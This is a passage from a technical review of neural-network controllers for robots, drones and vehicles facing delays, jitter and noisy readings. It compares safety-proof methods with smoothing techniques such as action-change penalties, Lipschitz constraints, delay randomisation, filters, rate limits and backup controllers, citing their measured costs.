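$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\,l(x),\; \min_{e}\, V\big(x+\Delta t\, f(x,\pi(x+e)),\; t+\Delta t\big)\Big\}.$$

At the end of the run, V equals l, and the software computes V backwards in time from there over a grid of states. If the machine starts in a state where V is positive at the starting time, it stays safe despite any errors within the assumed bound. If the controller is a network, the software first bounds the network's output over all the estimates x + e, then assumes the most harmful action in that range. This can make a safe state look unsafe, but not the reverse.

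Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets, on a simulated rover that must avoid an obstacle. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a run of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because the wrapping effect had accumulated. The comparison used a setting that encloses the set in a new box at every step, so other settings might narrow the gap. They also tested random simulation on a related rover task. Even with 10,000 runs from each grid state, it missed many states that their method had identified as unsafe.

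The method can also cover irregular timing, although the researchers did not use it for that. An old reading introduces a measurement error of at most the distance the machine has moved since. The rover in the comparison travels at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1 radian per second, and the analysis allowed errors of 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. If the sensors are otherwise exact, this covers readings up to 100 milliseconds old, even if their age varies from moment to moment. The age must include the time for which the rover holds each command. The analysis is more cautious than irregular timing requires, because it allows errors in any direction, including those that would put the rover somewhere it has never been.

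The main limit is the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each, the rover's three variables need a million points, but the quadcopter's twelve would need 10²⁴.

### Certificates for any constant delay

For some loops, a quick test proves stability at every constant delay, so the engineer doesn't need to know how long the delay is. The principle is easiest to see with one number:

$$x'(t) = -a\,x(t) + b\,x(t-\tau), \qquad a > b \ge 0.$$

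Suppose x has never been negative and its largest recent value is M. The delayed term can raise x at a rate of at most bM, while the undelayed term lowers it at a rate of ax. Since a is larger than b, x must fall whenever it is near M, however long the delay, although a longer delay makes the decay slower.

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, extend this to machines with many state variables and a feedforward network Φ in the loop:

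$$x'(t) = A_0\,x(t) + A_1\,x(t-\tau) + B\,\Phi\big(C\,x(t-\tau)\big).$$

The proof first sets lower and upper limits on the network's output, γ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂y, over a chosen range of non-negative measurements y. It then requires that if all state variables start non-negative, they stay non-negative. This holds if A₀ has no negative entries off its diagonal and B, C and A₁ + Bγ₁C have no negative entries at all. Finally, the loop must be stable without delay when the network's output equals its upper limit, γ₂y, which means that all eigenvalues of A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C have negative real parts.

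In their example with three state variables, the machine is unstable without the network. When all three variables have the same value z, the system reduces to

$$z'(t) = -5\,z(t) + c\,z(t-\tau).$$

Without the network, c is 9. The network's limits, −3 and −2.44, reduce it to between 0 and 1.68, well below 5. The simulated loop settled at delays of up to 16 seconds. Checking the conditions took about 0.00005 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming took 2.2 seconds in one of two test settings and could not prove stability in the other.

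The positivity condition excludes many ordinary controllers. In the example, the network can cancel the machine's own delayed push, but if it pushed back any harder, c would become negative and the proof would fail. The drone has a = 0 and b = −5, so it fails the test. Only systems that are stable at every delay can pass a test of this kind, and the drone becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 314 milliseconds.

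Montazeri and Siami's general theorem also requires a linear machine and a constant delay, and they do not work out how far from equilibrium the machine may start. In the example with one number, the argument also holds for varying delays, since M can be the largest value over the longest possible delay.

### A proof for every sequence of jitter

Schwarzmann and Lunze prove stability for every sequence of sampling intervals within a chosen bound. Both their machine and their controller are linear. They write each step as a step of the nominal length plus an error caused by jitter:

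$$x_{k+1} = A\,x_k + B\,u_k + \Delta(\varepsilon_k)\begin{pmatrix} x_k \\ u_k \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here x is the machine's state, u the command and ε the relative jitter. The matrix Δ depends only on the length of the current interval. Let δ be the largest factor by which Δ can stretch its input, and G the largest factor by which the nominal loop can scale the resulting errors as it turns them into new states and commands. If δG is below 1, each round of errors causes smaller errors in the next, so the errors shrink toward zero regardless of the order of long and short intervals. The same condition guarantees that there is a single energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that decreases at every step.

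Their example is a weakly damped machine, sampled every 100 milliseconds with jitter of up to 20%. This gives δ = 0.028, so G must be below about 35. The controller mentioned earlier, whose loop diverges when long and short intervals alternate, was designed without regard to jitter and had a G of about 3,000. When the researchers added the condition to the design, the resulting controller had a G of about 32 and stayed stable under the same alternation.

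The proof covers this second controller for jitter of up to 22%. A search over repeating patterns found no instability below 41.5%, so the true limit may be almost twice the proven one. The proof applies only to jitter in the sampling interval and leaves out latency, because in the model each new command takes effect at the moment of the reading. To include latency, the model would have to be extended, for example by adding the previous command to the state.

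To apply the theorem to a neural network, suppose a network without memory adds a correction to the linear controller's command, and the correction is never larger than ρ times the size of the machine's state. The theorem covers any extra error of limited size, whatever its cause, so the correction and the effect of jitter can both count toward that limit. In the example, 20% jitter limits ρ to about 0.03, so the network could change the command very little.

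For a network that supplies most of the control signal, the proof would have to use more detail, such as each unit's slope lying between 0 and 1. One Lyapunov function would then have to decrease for every allowed time interval and every allowed slope. If those slope limits hold only for a range of inputs, the proof must also show that the inputs never leave that range. For a recurrent network, the state used in the proof would also have to include the network's hidden state. Loose bounds make the proof harder, because a computed gain of twice the true value uses up twice as much of the allowance.

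### What the proofs assume

Each method covers a different part of the problem. None of these studies proves safety for a nonlinear machine controlled by a trained network under explicitly modelled jitter.

| Work | Timing covered | Machine | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues | Fixed periods | Linear and nonlinear | Small feedforward networks |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | Continuous action | Nonlinear, two state variables | Feedforward network with generated images |
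| Lin and colleagues | Continuous action with bounded state errors | Nonlinear, three state variables | Simple formula, planner or feedforward network |
| Montazeri and Siami | Any constant delay | Linear and positive | Feedforward network |
| Schwarzmann and Lunze | Any jitter up to a bound | Linear | Linear, with memory |

All of these analyses assume that the equations describe the machine. The airplane model in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks sets mass, moments of inertia and gravitational acceleration to 1 and does not calculate aerodynamic forces separately. CORA's proof that the airplane can violate its safety limits therefore applies only to those equations. The analysis of the taxiing aircraft covers only images that the generating network can produce, and a real camera may take others.

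The limits on errors and delays usually come from measurements. Lin and colleagues studied another controller for a taxiing aircraft and proved that it keeps the aircraft on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors in its estimated position and heading stay within certain limits. Those limits cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set. At 10 images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one falling outside the limits. One such error would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

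Delay bounds have the same weakness, because rare delays can be far longer than typical ones, as in the miniature car of Couto and colleagues. Schwarzmann and Lunze let the designer choose a smaller jitter bound to get better performance, but the designer must then show from timing measurements that the jitter stays within that bound.

Most of these proofs also treat the controller's arithmetic as exact. Teuber and colleagues showed how to include rounding for fixed-point numbers, and an engineer can similarly account for it here by slightly widening the network's output bounds. If rounding changes the drone's commanded speed by at most 0.00001 metres per second, the resulting height error without delay is at most 2 micrometres. The verification software also rounds its calculations. Schwarzmann and Lunze calculated δ from 1,000 jitter values and point out that the true maximum may lie between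 two of them. They give a formula that accounts for the values in between, but it produces a larger δ and so allows less jitter.

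## What makes the output steadier, and what does that cost?

Engineers can train a controller to be less sensitive, usually by penalising changes in its actions, or they can smooth and limit its commands while the machine runs. Both approaches also weaken or delay some responses that the machine needs. A few methods target other specific causes of variation. Real-time chunking addresses changes of plan, reproducible arithmetic addresses rounding, and penalties on the spread of predicted futures address runs that drift apart. Most other methods target noisy, late or irregular readings.

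### Penalising changes in the action

Networks trained by reinforcement learning often switch rapidly between extreme commands, because the usual reward doesn't discourage it. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a remedy called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). It subtracts two penalties from the quantity J that training maximises:

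$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|, \qquad \bar s_t \sim N(s_t,\sigma).$$

Here π(s) is the action for state s. The first penalty compares the actions at two successive steps. The second compares the current action with the action for a nearby state, which the software creates by adding random noise of size σ.

Suppose these penalties halve the lane-keeping network's response to drift, so it computes −(3e + 2v). The reading that came 10 milliseconds late now changes the command by 0.215 instead of 0.415. But if the car's drift really rises from 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second, the correction grows by only 0.2 instead of 0.4. The network receives the same drift value in both cases, so it can't weaken its response to the late reading without also weakening its response to real drift.

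Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone that had to rotate at the rates its pilot commanded. They trained ten networks from different random starts. For comparison, they flew a conventional controller and the best network from an earlier project, Neuroflight. The smoothness score is the frequency-weighted measure multiplied by 1,000, and lower is smoother.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
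|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight's best network | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Penalty on successive actions only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Penalty on nearby states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The average current fell by 79%, the basis for the paper's claim of almost 80% less power. The tracking error rose by 79%, although the drone still flew acceptably. The CAPS networks also had a simpler reward than Neuroflight, so the flights compare two whole training setups and don't isolate the effect of the penalties. Neuroflight's power use was easy to improve on, since the conventional controller tracked slightly better than Neuroflight with about a third of the current.

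The right strength of penalty depends on the task. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, a 2026 paper on steering robot policies, a robot arm with a weak CAPS penalty succeeded from 96.0% of 150 starting layouts, but only from 73.3% with a strong one. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, saw a related problem at sharp bends, where their smoothed car did not slow down and steer quickly enough. They therefore multiplied the penalties by a weight that falls when the car is slow or earning little reward:

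$$\lambda_{IR} = \sqrt{\text{speed} \times \text{reward}},$$

with both quantities scaled to between 0 and 1. In 100 simulated runs per network, the car completed the track in 59% of runs without penalties, 87% with fixed penalties and 95% with the adaptive weight. On a real track, the corresponding figures were 7, 9 and 11 of 15 attempts, which are too few to rule out chance. Smoothing improved performance in this task, probably because jerky steering was itself a cause of failure.

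### Deciding which actions should match

Adding random noise to a state can produce a situation that never occurs, such as a robot leg at an angle that contradicts its speed. Kwak and Hwang avoid this with a method called ASAP, which uses only states that the machine actually reached. They treat two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. A second output of the network, π_P, predicts the next action from the previous state, and training pulls the real action towards that prediction:

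$$L_S = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1})\|^2.$$

ASAP also includes a penalty from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS, on changes in the action's rate of change. The penalty is zero for a command that rises steadily through 1, 2 and 3, but large for one that goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1. The network can therefore make a big change as long as the change is steady.

Across six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by an average of 43% with the training method PPO and 28% with SAC. For the one-legged Hopper trained with PPO, it cut the score by almost 90%, while the reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691. CAPS improved smoothness slightly less, and its reward fell to 2,362. In a simulated reaching task, ASAP reduced a robot arm's average error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. Kwak and Hwang did not test ASAP on a real robot.

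The same laboratory has since found that a simpler penalty can do better. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise only the squared difference between successive actions. In their method, CATS, the penalty's weight starts at zero and grows steadily, so the network can learn the task before it learns to be smooth. They prove that this penalty also limits how much the network's actions differ between some nearby states. If two states can lead to the same next state, training pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other.

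The earlier methods were retested on Hopper with PPO. In the last two columns, noise changes each reading by up to 0.3 of its usual standard deviation.

| Method | Reward, no noise | Smoothness score, no noise | Reward, with noise | Smoothness score, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,658 | 1.16 | 1,852 | 1.83 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.47 | 2,040 | 0.84 |
| L2C2 (nearby states scaled to the last movement) | 2,704 | 1.50 | 1,987 | 1.94 |
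| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.44 | 1,959 | 0.81 |
| LipsNet++ (slope penalty and built-in filter) | 1,878 | 0.54 | 1,487 | 0.81 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.22 | 2,249 | 0.49 |

The gains in smoothness are clearer than those in reward, where the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these tests but took the settings for CAPS, L2C2 and ASAP from the earlier ASAP study, which may favour CATS. CATS lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 29 to 84% for the other methods.

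### Penalising the slope itself

Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP, penalise the network's sensitivity directly, and researchers have used them mainly on humanoid robots. *DAMP* (2026), which trains a walking humanoid, gives the penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a\mid s)\|^2\,\big],$$

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. During training, such a network usually outputs an average action and adds random noise to explore. If the noise has a fixed size σ, the penalty equals the sum of the squared slopes of the average action, divided by σ². For the lane-keeping network, that is (3² + 4²)/σ², or 25/σ².

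Training with the penalty encourages a low gain, but a small penalty does not prove that the gain is low, because the penalty is averaged over the states that occurred in training. In the lane-keeping network with the extra unit, the slope with respect to drift is 24 above the bend. If only 1% of the training states lie there, the average sum of squared slopes rises only from 25 to 31. The gain estimated from that average is about 5.5, but the true gain is about 24. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that an LCP controller still jittered in a double-pendulum task with noisy observations, and attributes this to the very small neighbourhood that the penalty covers.

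Spectral normalisation puts a proven limit on a network's gain. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes the method, which divides each layer's weights by the layer's norm. With common activation functions, the whole network then has a gain of at most 1, before any rescaling of its inputs and outputs. Like any global limit, this may rule out strong responses that the task needs.

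*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared LCP with other methods on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. With a basic reward penalty on action changes, commands to the lower body changed at an average of 12.0 radians per second. LCP reduced this to 8.8 with the same walking-speed error, 0.28 metres per second. A stronger reward penalty, which also covered changes in the rate of change, reduced it to 5.9 with an error of 0.30.

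Their own method sets limits on physical quantities such as joint acceleration, with tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. As a joint approaches its limit during training, the run becomes more likely to end early, in which case the network loses its future rewards. The method reduced the lower-body figure to 5.0, again with a speed error of 0.30. A sharper penalty near the limits led to fewer violations but raised the error to 0.38. On the real robot, arm commands changed 2.5 times more slowly than with the stronger reward penalty, while leg commands barely improved.

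### Choosing how far a robot gives way

A single limit on the gain treats every direction alike, but a humanoid may need a soft hand and a firm stance. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, let the engineer specify how stiffly the robot may resist a push in each direction. Their network sends each joint a target angle, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards the target with strength K_p. For one joint, the effective stiffness is

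$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p\,(1 - \alpha J),$$

where J is the slope of the network's output with respect to the joint angle, and α converts that output into an angle.

Suppose K_p is 100 newton-metres per radian. If the network keeps its target fixed when somebody pushes the joint, J is 0 and the stiffness is 100. If it moves the target by 0.6 radians for each radian the joint moves, J is 0.6 and the stiffness falls to 40. Making the robot softer than its underlying controller therefore requires a larger J, which an ordinary LCP penalty discourages. He and Nakamura instead convert the chosen stiffness limits into limits for the joints and penalise the network only when it exceeds them.

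This method also relies on a penalty, which doesn't guarantee that the stiffness stays within its limit. In simulation, the limit for a hand was set at 1,000 newtons per metre in one test and 200 in another, and a force of 40 newtons was then applied. The measured stiffness was about 1,000 in the first test and 400 in the second, where it was twice as high as intended. The hand moved about 4 centimetres in the first test and 10 in the second, and the larger movement would be a drawback in precise work.

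On a real G1 robot, the researchers tied a 2.5-kilogram weight to the hand with a rope and dropped it. The soft hand settled in 1.2 seconds, versus 2.4 for the baseline. When the robot stepped on foam pads, its body rotated about half as fast as it did with the baseline. The baseline had no penalty on action jitter and only weak penalties on joint motion, so a well-tuned ordinary controller might have come closer to these results.

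### Training with varied delays

Smoothing penalties don't teach a network to compensate for late information. For that, engineers vary the timing in the simulator. As *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) explains, the software draws a set of conditions φ, such as the delay, the jitter and the share of lost messages, and training maximises the average reward over all of them:

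$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim p(\varphi)}\big[R(\theta,\varphi)\big].$$

The range of delays differs between machines. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a drone's latency from a range of 4 to 36 milliseconds. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) delays motor commands by 0 to 10 milliseconds, with a new value each time the simulated robot restarts.

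Several teams found that such training affects whether a controller works on a real robot. For Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that motor delay and joint friction were the two essential conditions to vary. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) reports that simulated delay was essential to stop a humanoid from jittering. A random delay in every simulation made training difficult, so the researchers used a constant one-step delay in half of the simulations. Image-based drone controllers may need extra care, since *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* found them more sensitive to the choice of random conditions than the controllers they had learned from.

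Training with a constant delay may not be enough for a controller that communicates over a network. *CALF* (2026) found that training with a constant 50-millisecond delay helped only partly, because jitter and lost messages caused most of the drop in performance. The humanoid result doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since delays inside one robot probably vary less than those on a shared network.

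Training a controller for many delays can make it respond more slowly than necessary when the delay is short. For example, with a constant delay τ, the drone that corrects its height with a gain of k returns without overshooting only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. That allows a gain of about 37 per second at a delay of 10 milliseconds, but only about 9 at 40. A single fixed gain that avoids overshoot at both delays can't exceed the lower limit, so at 10 milliseconds the drone corrects its height at no more than a quarter of the speed it could otherwise use.

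### Elapsed time and pending actions as inputs

A network that receives the current delay as an input can respond quickly when the delay is short and gently when it is long. Providing the time between readings as an input helps in the same way. The lane-keeping network, for example, can learn to correct its drift estimate if it receives both offsets and the true interval. Unlike a smoothing penalty, this correction does not weaken the response to a real change in drift.

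The interval must vary during training, and the clock must be accurate. If a reading arrives on time but its timestamp is 10 milliseconds late, the network underestimates the drift and outputs a command of −2.27 instead of −2.6. A machine with several computers therefore needs synchronised clocks and a rule for handling implausible timestamps.

Supplying the network with its pending actions, the remedy described earlier for a constant delay, adds little computing time, but it makes the network's task larger and lets errors in the recorded actions affect later commands. Panchal and colleagues give their humanoid's network only its previous action.

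### Filters and rate limits

A low-pass filter works on the finished commands, so it reduces rapid variation whatever the cause. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) uses the simplest kind, a first-order filter, to smooth candidate actions during planning. With cutoff frequency f_c, it multiplies an oscillation of frequency f by

$$|H(f)| = \frac{f_c}{\sqrt{f^2+f_c^2}}, \qquad f_c = \frac{1}{2\pi\tau}.$$

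A time constant τ of 50 milliseconds gives a cutoff of 3.2 oscillations per second. The filter then reduces a tremor of 10 oscillations per second to 30% of its size and leaves 95% of a movement that repeats once a second. But if the command suddenly changes to a new value, the filter's output approaches it only gradually, as 1 − e^(−t/τ):

| Time after the change (ms) | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 230 |
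|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change applied | 18% | 63% | 86% | 95% | 99% |

The filter slows the response to emergencies as well as to noise. The car that needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second needs about half a metre more with the filter. The filter also doesn't remove every disturbance. If the late lane-keeping reading affects the command for one 50-millisecond step, the filtered command still reaches −2.86, enough to trigger the emergency rule at 2.8.

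Adding a filter after training is risky because the network hasn't learned how the machine responds with the filter in place. In a simple tracking task, Mysore and colleagues added filters tuned for a conventional controller to a trained network. Two types caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. If the filter is present during training, the network needs past actions as inputs, because the filter's output depends on them. The researchers made this work on simple tasks but not on their drone. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) also warns that filtering significantly weakens the response to disturbances.

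*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) moves the filter into training. A filter applied to a recording can use later actions as well as earlier ones, so it can smooth the actions without delaying them. A second network learns to produce these smoothed actions from the current reading alone, and only this network controls the machine. Shamass reports negligible lag, but the network can't act ahead of an event that its current reading gives no sign of.

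A rate limit caps how much a command can change per step. If a car may turn its wheels by at most 30 degrees per second, a faulty 5-degree command that lasts 20 milliseconds moves them by only 0.6 degrees. Small, slow corrections pass through without delay. But an evasive turn of 15 degrees takes half a second, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres. An engineer can set different limits for each direction, for example to let the brakes engage quickly and release slowly.

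### Hysteresis and backup controllers

When a controller chooses from a list, hysteresis prevents it from switching back and forth. The software keeps the current choice until another option's score exceeds it by a set amount h:

$$s_{\text{new}} > s_{\text{current}} + h.$$

Suppose a controller switches only when another option's score exceeds the current option's by more than a margin h. If measurement errors change the difference between the two scores by at most h, they can't make the controller switch back and forth while the true scores stay the same. However, the margin also delays switching when the situation really changes. If a better option's lead grows from zero at 0.5 per second and h is 0.1, the controller switches 0.2 seconds after that option takes the lead.

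Hysteresis also adds memory, so two runs that start with different choices can keep those choices even after their readings become identical, as with the previous advisory in ACAS Xu. Hysteresis therefore makes each run steadier but can prolong differences between runs.

A backup controller takes over when the machine leaves a region in which the network may act freely. The boundary must leave the backup enough room to succeed. In the braking example, a latency of 100 milliseconds and a distance check every 50 milliseconds can add as much as 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. The backup must therefore start braking 9.8 metres from an obstacle, even if the network could have steered around it from 9 metres. The switching logic can also fail, as it did on flight 44 of the AFTI/F-16.

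Another arrangement keeps a conventional controller running all the time and lets the network add only a small correction. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) tested this on a real robot arm with random delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds. The network worked on the arm after training only in simulation, although the tracking error was larger. Keeping the correction small limits both the harm a wrong one can do and how much the network can improve on the conventional controller.

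### The costs compared

| Method | Source of variation addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on action changes | Noisy or slightly shifted readings | Real drone used 79% less current (Mysore and colleagues) | 79% larger tracking error on that drone; longer training |
| Slope penalty (LCP) | Small changes in any input | Leg commands changed 27% more slowly in simulation (Panchal and colleagues) | Weaker responses, and no proven limit |
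| Spectral normalisation | Any change in the input | Mathematical proof | May rule out strong responses that the task needs |
| Stiffness limits by direction | Pushes and impacts | Real hand settled in half the time (He and Nakamura) | Larger movement under load; limits not guaranteed |
| Random delays in training | Latency and jitter | Two teams found simulated delay essential on real legged robots | Harder training; caution when delays are short |
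| Elapsed time as an input | Irregular intervals | Calculation for the lane-keeping car | Accurate clocks and varied timing in training |
| Pending actions as inputs | Commands that have yet to take effect | Common practice on drones and humanoids | More inputs to learn from |
| Low-pass filter, 50 ms | Rapid variation from any cause | Calculation: a tremor at 10 per second falls to 30% | Half a metre more to stop from 10 m/s |
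| Rate limit | Sudden jumps from any cause | Calculation: a 5-degree fault shrinks to 0.6 | Slow evasive manoeuvres |
| Hysteresis | Nearly equal scores | Calculation | Late switches; longer-lasting differences between runs |
| Backup controller | Dangerous actions from any cause | Calculation for a braking car | Early interventions; possible switching faults |
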